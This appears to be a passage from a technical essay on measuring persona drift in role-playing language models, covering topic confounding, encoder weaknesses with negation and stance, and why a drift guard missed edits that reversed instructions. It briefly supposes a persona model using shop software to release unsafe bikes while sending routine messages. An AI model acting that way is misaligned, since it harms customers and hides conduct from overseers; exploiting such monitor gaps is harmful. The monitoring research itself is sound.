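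Grammatical features can also show the direction of persona drift. Biber's multidimensional analysis looked for features that rise and fall together across many kinds of text. One resulting dimension runs from involved writing, with many contractions and uses of "I" and "you", to informational writing, with many nouns and prepositions. *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2025) used Biber's features to compare models with human writers. Models trained to follow instructions used present participle clauses at two to five times the human rate and differed from people more than models without that training did.

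An example of such a clause is the second half of "Your pads have worn out, making the bike unsafe to ride." If these clauses become more common in Ines's pooled replies and contractions become rarer, she is probably moving towards the model's default style. If her replies instead start to include the customer's slang, she is probably copying the customer. Delta could be the same in both cases, so the individual z-scores are worth checking as well as their average.

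## How a change of topic passes for drift

Early in her conversation, Ines said of a customer's squealing brakes, "Pads are gone. Don't ride it till I've changed them." Suppose the customer later mentions sore knees and she says, "Saddle's too low. Raise it or your knees will hurt." She is as gruff as before and still looking after the customer. But the two answers share one of their 19 distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.05. The polite answer about the brakes, which began "Great question!", scores 0.07 against the original, so by this measure the change of topic is a bigger change than the loss of her gruff voice.

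This is topic confounding, in which a change of subject raises the distance and looks like a change of persona.

### Subject, register and length

Word overlap and sentence embeddings both respond to a change of subject, because new subjects need new words and most encoders learn to place texts about the same thing close together. Haining Wang's survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (2023, latest version September 2026) describes a test of this in which Icard and colleagues embedded French and English texts with twelve models. With nine of the models, changing the topic of the French texts spread the embeddings out more than changing the style did, and the pattern was even clearer in English.

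A new subject affects style features less directly, often by calling for a different register (the language that suits a situation) or genre (the conventional form of a text, such as a recipe or a product review). If a customer asks Ines how to change an inner tube, her instructions will be full of "the" and "you". If he asks how she learned her trade, she will tell a story, with more "I" and more past tense. Burrows's Delta between the two answers could be large even though she was equally gruff in both.

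Function words depend on the topic more than people often assume. Mikros and Argiri compared articles about culture and politics by two Greek writers, and found that four of the ten frequent function words they tested varied significantly with the topic. Which writer used longer sentences also depended on the topic.

Genre can matter more than topic. Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues had 21 students write in six genres on six topics, and trained a program to identify which student wrote each text. It correctly identified the writer of 94 per cent of texts when the topic was not in its training data, but only 82 per cent when the genre was not.

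New subjects also change the length of answers, which changes raw counts such as the em dash count used in *ContextEcho*. A longer answer repeats more of its words, so the share of distinct words falls. Researchers have designed indices of vocabulary richness to correct for this, but Haining Wang reports that none is truly independent of length.

### A worked example with four distances

Suppose a developer asks Ines about brakes (topic A) at the start of a long conversation and about saddles (topic B) at the end. The developer also gets "fresh" answers by asking both questions in new conversations that contain only the persona prompt. The cosine distances below are invented, and each stands for an average over many answers.

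| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| Early answer on A and late answer on B | 0.36 |
| Fresh answer on A and fresh answer on B | 0.30 |
| Fresh answer on B and late answer on B | 0.11 |
| Two fresh answers on B | 0.08 |

Ines's fresh answers on the two topics are already 0.30 apart, so the 0.36 is not evidence of severe drift. Comparing fresh and late answers to the same question on B is more informative because only the preceding conversation differs. Those answers are 0.11 apart, and repeated fresh answers on B differ by 0.08, which is the noise floor, so the conversation had a small effect.

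It is tempting to subtract 0.30 from 0.36 and treat the remaining 0.06 as the effect of the conversation. This doesn't work, because a change of topic and a long conversation each move the embeddings in some direction as well as by some amount. For embeddings of length one, the average cosine distance between two groups of answers is half the squared straight-line distance between their centres, plus the average scatter within the groups. Assume that the scatter is the same for every group, so that it equals the noise floor of 0.08, and that early answers are like fresh ones. If t is the shift due to the topic and c is the shift due to the conversation, then

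fresh A to fresh B: ½‖t‖² + 0.08 = 0.30

fresh B to late B: ½‖c‖² + 0.08 = 0.11

early A to late B: ½‖t + c‖² + 0.08 = ½‖t‖² + ½‖c‖² + t · c + 0.08 = 0.36

So ½‖t‖² is 0.22 and ½‖c‖² is 0.03. Adding the noise floor brings the total to 0.33. The remaining 0.03 of the 0.36 is t · c, which depends on how closely the directions of the two shifts match. Subtracting 0.30 from 0.36 gives 0.06, twice the conversation's effect of 0.03, because the result still includes t · c.

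The term can also be negative. After a long talk about brakes, Ines might bring up brakes when someone asks about saddles, and her late answers would then be closer to her early ones. If the other three distances stayed the same, the distance between early A and late B could range from about 0.17 to 0.47, and the subtraction would give between −0.13 and 0.17 for the same effect.

Subtracting 0.08 from 0.11 is sound as long as late answers vary as much as fresh ones. If they vary more, part of the 0.03 difference comes from the extra variation.

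### Programs that recognise the subject instead of the author

Authorship researchers have long asked whether their programs recognise writers or only subjects. In *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis* (2020), Bischoff and colleagues tested this with fan fiction, where a domain is the fictional world in which a story is set. They trained programs on authors writing in certain domains, then tested them on the same authors with the domains swapped. Haining Wang reports that the accuracy of a program using character trigrams (strings of three characters) fell from 100 per cent to 44.6 per cent, and that of a second type of program from 98.9 to 67.4 per cent. The perfect score had therefore depended heavily on the domain.

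Tests meant to remove the effect of topic can leave some of it in. Sawatphol and colleagues built a model that judged whether two texts had the same author using only content words, the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that convey a text's subject. On a benchmark labelled cross-topic, the model reached an AUROC of 0.96 on random samples and still reached 0.95 on samples the team had chosen to control for topic.

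Content words also reflect personal taste, such as a habit of writing "terrific" where others write "great", so this doesn't prove that the model was relying on topic. Still, a high score on a test labelled cross-topic is not enough to show that a measure is unaffected by topic.

Comparing texts from the same conversation is a stricter test. When Wegmann and colleagues trained a style encoder without controlling for content, it distinguished same-author from different-author pairs of Reddit comments with an AUROC of 0.79. When the comments by different authors came from the same conversation, its AUROC fell to 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

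### Does style or content matter more to the encoder?

Wegmann and colleagues also built a test called STEL-or-Content, which checks whether an encoder is more sensitive to style than to content. For example, the encoder might compare the informal sentence "gonna be late, sorry!" with two alternatives. One has the same meaning in a formal style ("I apologise, but I shall be late"), and the other is informal but about something else ("that film was so good lol"). The encoder passes if it places the original closer to the sentence about the film than to the formal apology.

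Random guessing would score 0.5. RoBERTa, a language model not trained on style, scored 0.05, so it nearly always placed the original closer to the sentence with the same meaning. Training on authorship without controlling for content raised the score to 0.24, and choosing the different-author examples from the same conversation raised it to 0.42. Even the best of these encoders therefore gave content more weight than style on average.

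The average hides large differences between kinds of style. Here are the results for the best encoder and its counterpart without content control.

| Difference in style | Without content control | With conversation control |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or informal | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Complex or simple | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Contractions or full forms | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Digits in place of letters ("nb3r") | 0.06 | 0.03 |

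The encoder with conversation control might well detect Ines slipping from gruff to formal even if the subject changed too, but if she only stopped using contractions, the change of subject would probably hide it.

The test is harsher than most drift measurements because the alternative with the same content is a paraphrase that often shares many words with the original, whereas two answers about brakes usually have less in common. Wegmann and colleagues also warn that an encoder could do well just by placing texts with the same content far apart. They doubt that theirs does this, because it recognised authors about as accurately whether or not the comments came from the same conversation.

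More recent encoders have the same weakness. The benchmark from Rivera Soto and colleagues includes a broader version of this test, along with same-author tests of varying difficulty. Topic helps to tell authors apart in the easy tests but not in the hard ones. CISR is the encoder from Wegmann and colleagues. All scores are out of 100.

| Encoder | Style against content | Same author, easy | Same author, hard |
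|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | 44.2 | 75.5 | 62.2 |
| CISR | 32.3 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| STAR | 14.1 | 88.4 | 58.3 |
| LUAR (Reddit version) | 10.6 | 86.6 | 61.2 |

STAR and LUAR do better than CISR and StyleDistance when topic helps, but worse when it doesn't. LUAR loses 25 points between the easy and hard tests, while CISR loses 14. Some of that loss may be due to style rather than topic, since Haining Wang notes that the hard texts in one of the source tasks are also more alike in style. StyleDistance leads CISR by 12 points in the first column, but its training data included two of the eleven datasets behind that column. Without the overlapping data, the lead shrinks to about 2 points.

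Function-word measures have this problem too. On a differently weighted average of the style-against-content tests, they scored 14.5, almost the same as the general sentence encoder all-mpnet (14.6), while StyleDistance scored 44.0. This is probably because two versions of the same sentence share much of their grammar.

CISR and StyleDistance are therefore better choices than LUAR for conversations that change subject, but even with them, comparing an answer about brakes with one about saddles is not reliable.

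### SPASM's personas and their problems

Luo and Laban also used embeddings to test whether conversations with the same persona resemble one another. For each of nine pairings of client and responder models, they generated ten conversations for each of 500 personas. They joined all the client's messages in a conversation into one text, embedded it with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and reduced the result to 50 numbers. Then they checked whether each conversation's nearest neighbour had the same persona.

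It did in 50 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the pairing, and in at least 82 per cent for eight of the nine pairings. Chance would give 2 per cent. Luo and Laban conclude that the embeddings contain a meaningful persona signal.

However, each persona also fixes what the client talks about. SPASM assigns every client one of 44 domains, such as a legal or financial issue, along with an occupation and a city. The model that writes the persona description is told to cover the person's background and current concern and to leave out speaking style. So all ten conversations with a client worried about retirement are likely to be about retirement.

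A rough calculation shows how much the domain alone could achieve. The 2 per cent chance level is what 50 personas with ten conversations each would produce. All 500 personas would give 0.2 per cent, so the test probably used a tenth of the dataset. Imagine an encoder that recognises the domain of a conversation and nothing else. If k other personas share a client's domain, the nearest neighbour has the right persona with probability

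9 / (9 + 10k)

because nine of the client's own conversations compete with 10k others. With 50 personas spread at random over 44 domains, this averages about 0.58. The client's job, city and particular worry could account for much of the rest.

The result still shows that clients mostly stuck to the problem and background they were given, which is part of keeping a persona. It gives little evidence of whether they kept the same manner or values. In a better test, every persona would discuss every concern, just as the students wrote in every genre on every topic. Researchers could then find the most similar conversation about a different concern and check whether it has the same persona.

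Luo and Laban's clustering results raise the same doubt. With GPT-4o-mini as the client, the distance within a persona was 0.09 when the responder was also GPT-4o-mini and 0.34 when it was DeepSeek-V3.2. Luo and Laban suggest that conversations are more coherent when both sides use the same model, but the smallest distance, 0.08, came from DeepSeek clients talking to GPT-4o-mini. The choice of responder seems to matter more than whether the two models match, possibly because some responders bring up more new subjects.

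These figures are hard to interpret because the paper defines the within-persona distance in two conflicting ways, as the average distance between pairs of conversations and as the distance to the persona's average. For ten tightly grouped conversations, the first would be about 2.2 times the second. The between-persona distance, which is about 0.5 in every pairing, is also defined both as the average distance between conversations with different personas and as the distance to the nearest other persona's average. The second definition would mean much clearer separation, since even the closest other persona would be that far away.

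### Asking the same question

With a fixed probe, the model answers the same question each time, but its answers can still reflect the topic of the conversation, even if the question, unlike one of Luo and Laban's, doesn't mention "this situation". Asked "What matters most in your job?" at the start, Ines might say, "Doing it right." After thirty turns about brakes, she might say, "Brakes that work." Her values haven't changed, but an encoder would probably place the two answers some distance apart.

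A narrower probe, such as asking the persona Ines what she would say to a customer who wants a bike back before it's ready, leaves less room for answers to borrow words from the conversation. Developers can also count the words that probe answers share with the conversation. If late answers share many more than baseline answers do, borrowing may explain part of the distance between them.

For ordinary turns, the equivalent is to send the user's late message to a fresh copy of the model and compare its answer with the late one, as was done on B. But late messages often make no sense alone. A question like "What about the other one?" has to be rewritten before a fresh copy can answer it. The late answer may also use facts from the conversation that the fresh copy doesn't know, such as the customer's bad knees. Adding those facts to the rewritten question reduces the difference, but takes work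 for every message.

Preparing a reference set that covers several subjects takes less work than matching the subject. In an authorship study by Sapkota and colleagues, programs trained on a mix of topics recognised writers on a new topic better than programs trained on a single topic. This held in all 24 comparisons, even when both had the same number of training texts. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 18.8 to 26.4 per cent. The gain is modest, so a varied reference set does not replace matching the subject.

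### Removing the subject from the text

Content masking replaces words that reveal the subject with placeholders, so "Pads are gone" might become "X are gone". This can make programs that count words or characters much more accurate. In Stamatatos's study of newspaper columns, included in Haining Wang's survey, masking the less frequent words raised accuracy from 66.2 to 75.1 per cent on new topics and from 39.4 to 58.9 per cent in new genres.

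The effect of masking depends on which words are masked. On a similar set of columns, Sundararajan and Woodard raised accuracy on new topics from 70.4 to 80.3 per cent by masking names. When they masked all common nouns, accuracy was 69.1 per cent, slightly lower than with no masking. On a collection from a single domain, masking common nouns lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. Common nouns evidently carry information about the writer as well as the subject.

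Learned encoders seem to benefit less from masking. When Kim and colleagues masked words by part of speech, their encoder's score for finding texts by the same author fell from 22.6 to 19.1 out of 100. A mask learned from data raised it to 24.7. Haining Wang points out that the studies differ in too many ways to show why masking helps some methods and harms others. Masking carries an added risk for personas, because it may remove words that are part of the character's voice, such as a pirate's "matey".

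Bischoff and colleagues trained a model to represent style while suppressing signs of the domain. Their results were promising, but they warn that the training needs more data than most practical projects can collect, especially when there are several domains to suppress.

### Adjusting the score afterwards

A developer can also correct the distances between texts without changing the texts. Ko and Geiping, for example, subtract each topic's average embedding. This assumes that a topic shifts every response's embedding by the same amount in the same direction, which would be false if, for instance, the models in a debate reacted to its topic in different ways.

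Another option is to fit a line to many conversations:

expected distance = a + b × topic difference + c × turn number

The topic difference could be measured as the distance between the two user messages, and c would then estimate how much the distance between the replies grows per turn when the subject stays the same. The user's messages are a better basis than the model's replies because drift can itself change the subject of the replies. If Ines starts bringing up mindfulness unprompted, a correction based on her replies would remove that sign of drift.

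No such correction can work if topic and turn number always change together. If every customer asks about repairs first and chats about holidays later, the data contain no late questions about repairs to compare with the early ones. In simulated conversations, the developer can avoid this by using each order of topics half the time, so that early and late answers cover the same subjects overall. In stored logs, the order of topics is already fixed. Attempts to model the topic and factor it out are rare among the authorship studies in Haining Wang's survey.

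### Personas that change with the subject

Some personas should sound different on different subjects. Wegmann and colleagues give the example of people who write formally about their careers and informally about their hobbies. If Ines moves from dangerous brakes to old steel frames, her tone should change from harsh to tender. Even a style measure completely unaffected by topic would show a large change, though she is in character throughout.

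Comparing replies on the same subject solves this problem, because Ines would also be tender about old frames in a new conversation. Masking topic words hides what would explain her change of tone.

But comparing a late answer with a fresh answer to the same message can also miss a loss of persona. Suppose the model can't stay gruff when a customer mentions a death in the family, and turns into a polite assistant even if that is the first message. The fresh and late answers will both be polite, so the distance between them will be small even though both have lost the persona. To detect this, the developer needs an answer to the same message written in Ines's voice.

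## Changes of values that similarity scores miss

A persona's values can change while the distance between its texts stays small, and a change of subject can produce a large distance even when the persona is intact.

Suppose we probe Ines by asking what she does with unsafe bikes, and her reference answer is "I won't return a bike with bad brakes." The table shows four answers she might give later and their Jaccard similarity to the reference.

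| Later answer | Wording | Values | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I won't return any bike with bad brakes." | Kept | Kept | 0.78 |
| "Nobody rides off until it stops properly." | Changed | Kept | 0 |
| "I will return a bike with bad brakes." | Kept | Changed | 0.78 |
| "Customers can take that risk themselves." | Changed | Changed | 0 |

Similarity scores are fairly reliable for the first and last answers but misleading for the middle two, as they were for the hospital assistant's promise about patient records.

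If a developer tested Jaccard distance on equal numbers of all four cases, its AUROC for detecting changed values would be 0.5, the same as guessing. If the test contained only the middle two cases, the AUROC would be 0, because every harmless rewording would be further from the reference than every text that broke a rule.

The middle two are also what people tend to write. A writer usually reverses a commitment by adding or swapping a word, but rewording it faithfully means replacing most of the words. In the texts Scott Frias used for *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, natural reversals had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 to the original sentence, compared with about 0.06 for faithful rewrites.

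### A test that includes all four cases

Frias wanted to know whether encoders respond to the wording of an instruction or to what it tells the reader to do. A fair test needs rewrites that reverse the instruction and rewrites that preserve it, with both kinds sharing the same number of words with the original. These are hard to write. In Frias's first, handwritten set, two groups that should have matched had average word overlaps of 0.721 and 0.520. Frias therefore had a model generate the final set, and matched the overlap for each original sentence without using any encoder.

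The final set has ten original sentences for each of two tasks. The first task is to tell whether two hypotheses make the same claim, and the second is to tell whether a rewritten instruction keeps the original constraint. Each original has four variants, one for each combination of same or opposite decision and close or distant wording, which makes 80 pairs. Frias ran nine encoder configurations, built from seven trained encoders, on both tasks.

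| What the cosine had to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Close wording from distant wording | 0.975 to 1.000 |
| Same decision from opposite decision, with word overlap matched | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Distant rewrites from close reversals | 0.000 to 0.040 |
| Paraphrases from full reversals at an overlap of about 0.72, two strongest encoders | 0.79 to 0.90 |

Every configuration separated close from distant wording almost perfectly, partly because Frias had made the two groups very different. When the groups differed in overlap by only 0.08 to 0.16, the AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.93, so the cosine also responds to smaller differences in wording, but less reliably.

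Results for the decision varied much more. The typical configuration scored about 0.73, while the one used in a working product scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other.

The third row of the table uses the same encoders and some of the same pairs, but leaves out the close paraphrases and the distant reversals. A developer who collected test sentences in the natural way would see similar figures and conclude that encoders get negation backwards. Frias nearly drew that conclusion from an early comparison, in which reversals moved the embedding less than rewrites did in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. This was briefly one of the audit's headline findings. But the reversals shared far more words with the originals than the rewrites did. When overlap was matched, reversals moved the embedding more than rewrites in 29 of 36 comparisons.

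Some encoders can therefore detect reversal. The two strongest, bge and mxbai, usually distinguished a reversal from a paraphrase when both kept most of the original words. But in natural texts wording is tied to meaning in a misleading way, and a score that responds to both will mostly reflect the wording.

These figures are rough, since each cell of the design has only ten pairs. The best result, 0.900 for bge, has a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 matched comparisons between reversals and paraphrases were clearly better than chance. One model generated all the pairs, which resemble short instructions about software or clinical work, and one person labelled them. None of the pairs were written in character, so the results might differ for a persona's answers.

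### The drift guard that approved everything

Frias also tested the working product, a drift guard that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine distance exceeds 0.4. It raised no alarms for 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction. One edit changed an order to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an order to administer it, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

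The guard also raised no alarms for 15 faithful rewrites. The largest distance that any of the 56 edits produced was 0.168, too small to trigger the alarm. A better threshold would have helped little. Frias searched for the best one using the test data itself, and it barely beat guessing. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad edits caught and the share of faithful rewrites passed, was 0.573 on one set of edits and 0.550 on the other, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

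Negation was not the guard's worst problem. The table shows how well its distance ranked each kind of edit above the faithful rewrites.

| Edit | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" becomes "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The result for weaker obligations is a concern for persona drift because a model may soften a rule long before it reverses one. Ines could go from "The brakes must work before it leaves" to "The brakes should work before it leaves" without the similarity score flagging the change.

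### Three repairs that did not hold up

Switching to a better encoder did not fix the guard. Frias replaced only the guard's encoder, using mxbai, one of the two that did well when word overlap was matched. Balanced accuracy was 0.485 on the first set of edits and 0.433 on the second. The stronger encoder had no advantage because the edits and rewrites in these sets again differed in how many words they shared with the originals.

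A second repair added word overlap to the guard's cosine, so that a formula could account for the wording. Frias fitted the formula on the 80 balanced pairs and predicted in writing that it would work. It reached 0.750 on the first set but 0.533 on the second, which was written in a separate session without access to the first set or the code. In the first set, faithful rewrites had an average overlap of 0.33 with the original, compared with 0.65 for bad edits. In the second, the overlap of faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. The formula depended on a link between wording and meaning that changed from one session to the next.

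The third repair replaced the encoder with a natural language inference model, which takes two texts together and estimates whether one supports or contradicts the other. Its AUROC was 0.831 on the first set and 0.533 on the second. These results come from one such model on small sets, so they don't rule out a better model. They show that a method can work well on examples from one source and fail on examples from another.

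### What encoders do with "not"

The drift guard handled negation at roughly chance level, but other encoders do better. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. Cao then checked whether encoders placed the original sentence closer to its partner or to its negation.

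When people had rated the partner as nearly equivalent to the original (0.8 to 1), the encoders placed the original closer to the partner than to the negation in 77.25 per cent of cases on average. When people had rated the partner between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer about half the time. So these encoders place a negated sentence about as close to the original as a sentence that agrees with it except for some important details.

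The 77.25 per cent looks far better than Frias's results for distant rewrites and close reversals, probably because this dataset's paraphrases keep more of the original's words. One of Cao's examples pairs "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Their Jaccard similarity is 0.5, compared with 0.06 for Frias's faithful rewrites. Even in this example, eight of the nine encoders that Cao lists placed the original closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie.

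In a harder test, an encoder must pick the true paraphrase from three options that mix negation with opposites, such as "not cold" for "warm". Guessing would score 33.3 per cent. The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, which Platnick and colleagues used to score their quiz about Alice and Bob's identities, scored 31.3 per cent. Eight newer encoders averaged 58.6 per cent, and Cao's best result, 81.8 per cent, came from an encoder built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. An identity score that uses all-mpnet-base-v2 could therefore easily miss that a candidate had switched sides on a policy.

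Cao also found a cheap way to improve an existing encoder. For a text t with paraphrase p and negation n, all as embeddings of length one, dimension k's term in the cosine similarity favours the paraphrase by

vₖ = tₖpₖ − tₖnₖ

Averaging vₖ over many training examples and dividing by the largest average gives v̄ₖ, which shows how useful the dimension is for recognising negation. Each dimension then gets the weight

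wₖ = exp(a v̄ₖ) / [exp(a v̄₁) + … + exp(a v̄_D)]

where D is the number of dimensions and a controls how strongly the weights favour the useful ones. The encoder itself doesn't change.

Weights learned from only 200 training examples raised the eight newer encoders' accuracy on the harder test from 59.2 to 73.7 per cent. On the easier test, weights learned from simple negations raised accuracy from 77.25 to 81.93 per cent but lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings by about one point out of 100. When Cao applied the same weights to the harder test, accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. A developer would therefore do best to train the weights on the kinds of reversal that matter for the persona.

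Inserting any word shifts a sentence's embedding a little, so a shift after adding "not" might have nothing to do with meaning. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (*Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, 2026) controlled for this by inserting "not" into some copies of a sentence and a harmless "a" or "the" into others. They then measured the overlap between the two distributions of cosine similarity, from 0 for complete separation to 1 for no difference.

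A Dutch encoder had an overlap of 0.02 on short descriptions of job skills, so it separated the two kinds of insertion almost completely. On Dutch web pages, its overlap was 0.09 for short sentences and 0.29 for sentences of all lengths. Two other encoders had overlaps above 0.94 on all six datasets. Keuren and colleagues inserted the words at random positions, which produced many ungrammatical sentences. Their overlap figure also doesn't show which insertion moved the embedding further, and with one encoder, FastText, the harmless word moved it further.

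The effect of length agrees with the earlier arithmetic on averaging, in which one changed sentence barely affected the score of a long answer. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a 44-word sentence about funding for university grants. Adding "not" gave a cosine similarity of 0.98, while adding a harmless "very well" gave 0.96. This is a single example, and "very well" is two words, but it shows how little reversing the meaning of a long sentence can change its similarity score.

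### Encoders trained to tell for from against

People arguing for and against a claim usually give different reasons, so their arguments may have few words in common. General encoders still place the two arguments close together because they are about the same topic.

Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested this with a search task in which the encoder receives a claim and an instruction to find arguments for or against it. With the strongest of three encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7 per cent of the results were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Deleting the word that specified the side, such as "supporting", changed the similarity to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average.

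The team then trained the encoders on triplets of a query, an argument on the requested side and one on the other side of the same claim. This cut Qwen's wrong-side results to 2 per cent. On a different set of arguments, however, the share of its results that were on the right side but about the wrong claim rose from 5.6 to 12.9 per cent, and for a second encoder, Instructor-XL, from 7.5 to 22.6 per cent. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse. The encoders had learned to detect words of support or rejection and gave less weight to what the argument was about.

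A drift score built on such an encoder might treat "I won't return a bike with bad brakes" as similar to "I won't work Sundays", since both are refusals. This might be tolerable with a fixed probe, because most answers would be about brakes. It would be a bigger problem for ordinary turns, where Ines refuses many things for many reasons.

Additional training data reduced the problem for Qwen, the strongest encoder. The team added triplets whose wrong answer came from a different claim. They also had a model rewrite arguments to take the other side while changing few words, so that the encoder couldn't rely on differences in vocabulary. The rewritten pairs averaged a Jaccard similarity of 0.59, compared with 0.09 for ordinary pairs. On a third dataset, Qwen's off-topic results fell from 11.7 to 7.8 per cent. The other two encoders regained some accuracy on topic but lost accuracy on stance.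 For Instructor-XL, adding the triplets from other claims raised wrong-side results from 17.5 to 31.4 per cent.

### Measuring whether people changed their minds

A stance score can also show which way a text has moved. A researcher embeds a statement for each side and measures how far a text lies along the line between them. If p and q are the embeddings of the statements for and against, and e is the embedding of the text, then

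stance = e · (p − q) / ‖p − q‖

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, used this method in an experiment with 403 American adults. Each participant debated a chatbot for three rounds about either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. The chatbot had instructions to argue against the participant's view. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on their topic before and after the debate, so the researchers could compare changes in their writing with changes in the views they reported.

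The team scored all 1,209 participant turns in three ways. A judge model, GPT-5.5, rated each turn's agreement with the statement from 0 to 100. Two encoders, one trained for stance, placed each turn on the line between the two sides. By all three measures, participants moved towards the chatbot's position on average, and they moved more slowly on surveillance than on social media. Across single turns, the judge's ratings correlated with the two encoders' scores at 0.55 and 0.65.

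The methods gave different results when Liu and colleagues looked at individuals. They subtracted each person's first-round stance from the third-round stance and compared the difference with the change the person reported. The shift in the judge's ratings correlated modestly with the reported change, but the embedding-based shift did not correlate significantly, even though one encoder had been trained for stance.

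A method can detect a group's shift without reliably measuring each member's, because averaging reduces noise. Over two rounds, the stance-trained encoder showed an average shift of about 0.5 standard deviations. Suppose the error in measuring one person's shift has a standard deviation of 1 on this scale. The standard error of the average across 403 people would then be only 0.05, so the group's shift would be obvious, while any one person's score could easily have the wrong sign. Similarly, a drift score may show that one system prompt causes more drift than another across hundreds of conversations and still be useless for deciding whether a single conversation has drifted.

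The comparison between the judge and the encoders is weaker evidence than it first seems. It was exploratory, and a significant correlation next to a non-significant one doesn't prove that the two correlations differ. The participants were also people, who can hold views they don't express, and a persona's text may relate to its later behaviour differently.

The line between the two sides also worked much better for social media than for surveillance. Liu and colleagues found that it separated the chatbot's turns from the participants' opening turns, which mostly took the opposite side, by 1.42 standard deviations for social media but only 0.37 for surveillance. A developer who measures two of a persona's values this way can't assume that equal shifts in the scores mean equal changes in the values.

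In the same study, a change in wording could be mistaken for a change in attitude even without embeddings. Scores from a toxic-language classifier fell sharply over the three rounds, but the fall disappeared when the team replaced topic words such as "stupid" with neutral ones. Participants had at first repeated the statement that social media makes people stupid, and they stopped doing so without becoming any more polite.

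### Asking a persona what it values

None of these studies asked a persona about its values, so applying their results to a probe that does, such as Luo and Laban's probe about values and principles, is an inference. Luo and Laban assume that embeddings barely change under paraphrase. Even if that is true, it would only prevent false alarms and wouldn't guarantee a large distance when a value changes.

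Suppose Ines's late answer restates all her rules in new words and lies 0.10 from the reference. In Frias's unmatched comparison, reversals moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times less than restatements. At those ratios, an answer that kept her wording but reversed a rule would lie only about 0.01 to 0.04 from the reference. Luo and Laban's reductions in drift were about this size. A reduction of 0.04 could mean that the new labels prevented a reversal, or that the client reworded its answers slightly less.

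However, a model writes a new answer rather than editing its old one. If it has abandoned a rule, it may explain why, in words the old answer didn't contain. The distance between the answers would then rise, but it would also rise if the model explained the same rule differently. A higher distance therefore doesn't show whether the rule has changed.

Similarity scores are more likely to miss a change of values when the model copies from the system prompt. The persona description stays in the model's context, so the model can reuse phrases from it while softening the commitment, as in "I try not to return a bike with bad brakes." That is close to the change from "must" to "should" that the drift guard handled worst.

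A narrower question avoids much of this. The developer could ask Ines, "A customer wants his bike back today, but the pads are worn through. Do you give it to him? Answer yes or no." A program can compare the answers exactly, without an encoder. Like Li and colleagues' functions, such questions test only the rules that someone thought to ask about. The developer could use a list of them to cover the commitments that matter most, and keep the open question for changes that nobody expected.

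### When the words stay the same and the conduct changes

A better encoder can't help if the stated values never change. If Ines gives the same answer to a probe before and after a conversation, then x and r are the same text, and

d(f(x), f(r)) = d(f(r), f(r)) = 0

for any encoder f and any distance d. She may meanwhile have started handing back bikes with bad brakes. A judge that read only the probe answers would miss this too. The ADHD study found a similar gap, although it concerned symptoms rather than values.

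Scoring ordinary turns captures more of the model's conduct, but the replies alone are sometimes not enough to judge it. "You're good to ride" is correct if Ines has just fitted new brake pads, and dangerous if the old ones have worn through. The wording is the same in both cases, so the distance between the replies is zero. A judge or a program needs the inspection results to tell them apart.

Some conduct doesn't appear in the replies. If Ines can operate the shop's booking software, she might use it to release an unsafe bike and send the customer the usual message that it's ready. The developer would learn more by checking the software's log and counting the released bikes that had failed inspection. Conversely, a persistent customer might get Ines to say "It's your call", which sounds like a change of values, even though she keeps the bike in the shop until the brakes work. The count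 would then show that she hadn't released an unsafe bike.

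## Testing a drift score before relying on it

After choosing a reference, an encoder and a distance, a developer can find out what the drift score responds to by running it on texts with known changes.

### The Construct Validity Protocol

*The Proxy Presumption* describes a procedure that can be used to test a drift score, called the Construct Validity Protocol. A construct is what researchers want to measure, such as persona drift, and a proxy is the number they calculate in its place. For example, the proxy could be the cosine distance between Ines's late answer to a probe and the average of five answers she gave before the conversation. The protocol has three phases: define the construct, design the proxy, and collect evidence that the proxy measures the construct.

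In the definition phase, the developer writes down what counts as drift, which parts of the persona it covers (here, Ines's gruff manner and her refusal to release unsafe bikes) and what else could move the score, such as topic or length. The definition must also address justified changes. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026), for instance, tells its judge model not to penalise a revised preference if the dialogue clearly establishes a lasting change. The developer then collects examples of clear drift, no drift and borderline cases, such as Ines telling an injured customer, "Sorry about the knee." After running the score on these examples, the developer asks people who know the persona whether the ranking makes sense. If people can't agree whether a borderline case is drift, the definition needs more work.

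The design phase tries to reduce the influence of everything that isn't drift. Some of the protocol's suggestions would backfire here. Rewriting every text in a neutral tone before embedding it removes differences of style, but it would also remove Ines's gruffness. A better fit is counterfactual neutralisation:

adjusted score = f(observed text) − f(rewritten text)

where f is the original score and the rewritten text keeps the topic but lacks the thing being measured. For Ines, that would be her late answer rewritten as she ought to have said it. As with the brakes and saddles, though, subtracting distances leaves a term that depends on the directions of the changes. Measuring the distance from the late answer straight to its rewritten version avoids that term, though the result still depends on who did the rewriting.

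The evidence phase consists of five checks, which the protocol calls Validity Cards.

| Card | Question | Check for Ines's score |
|---|---|---|
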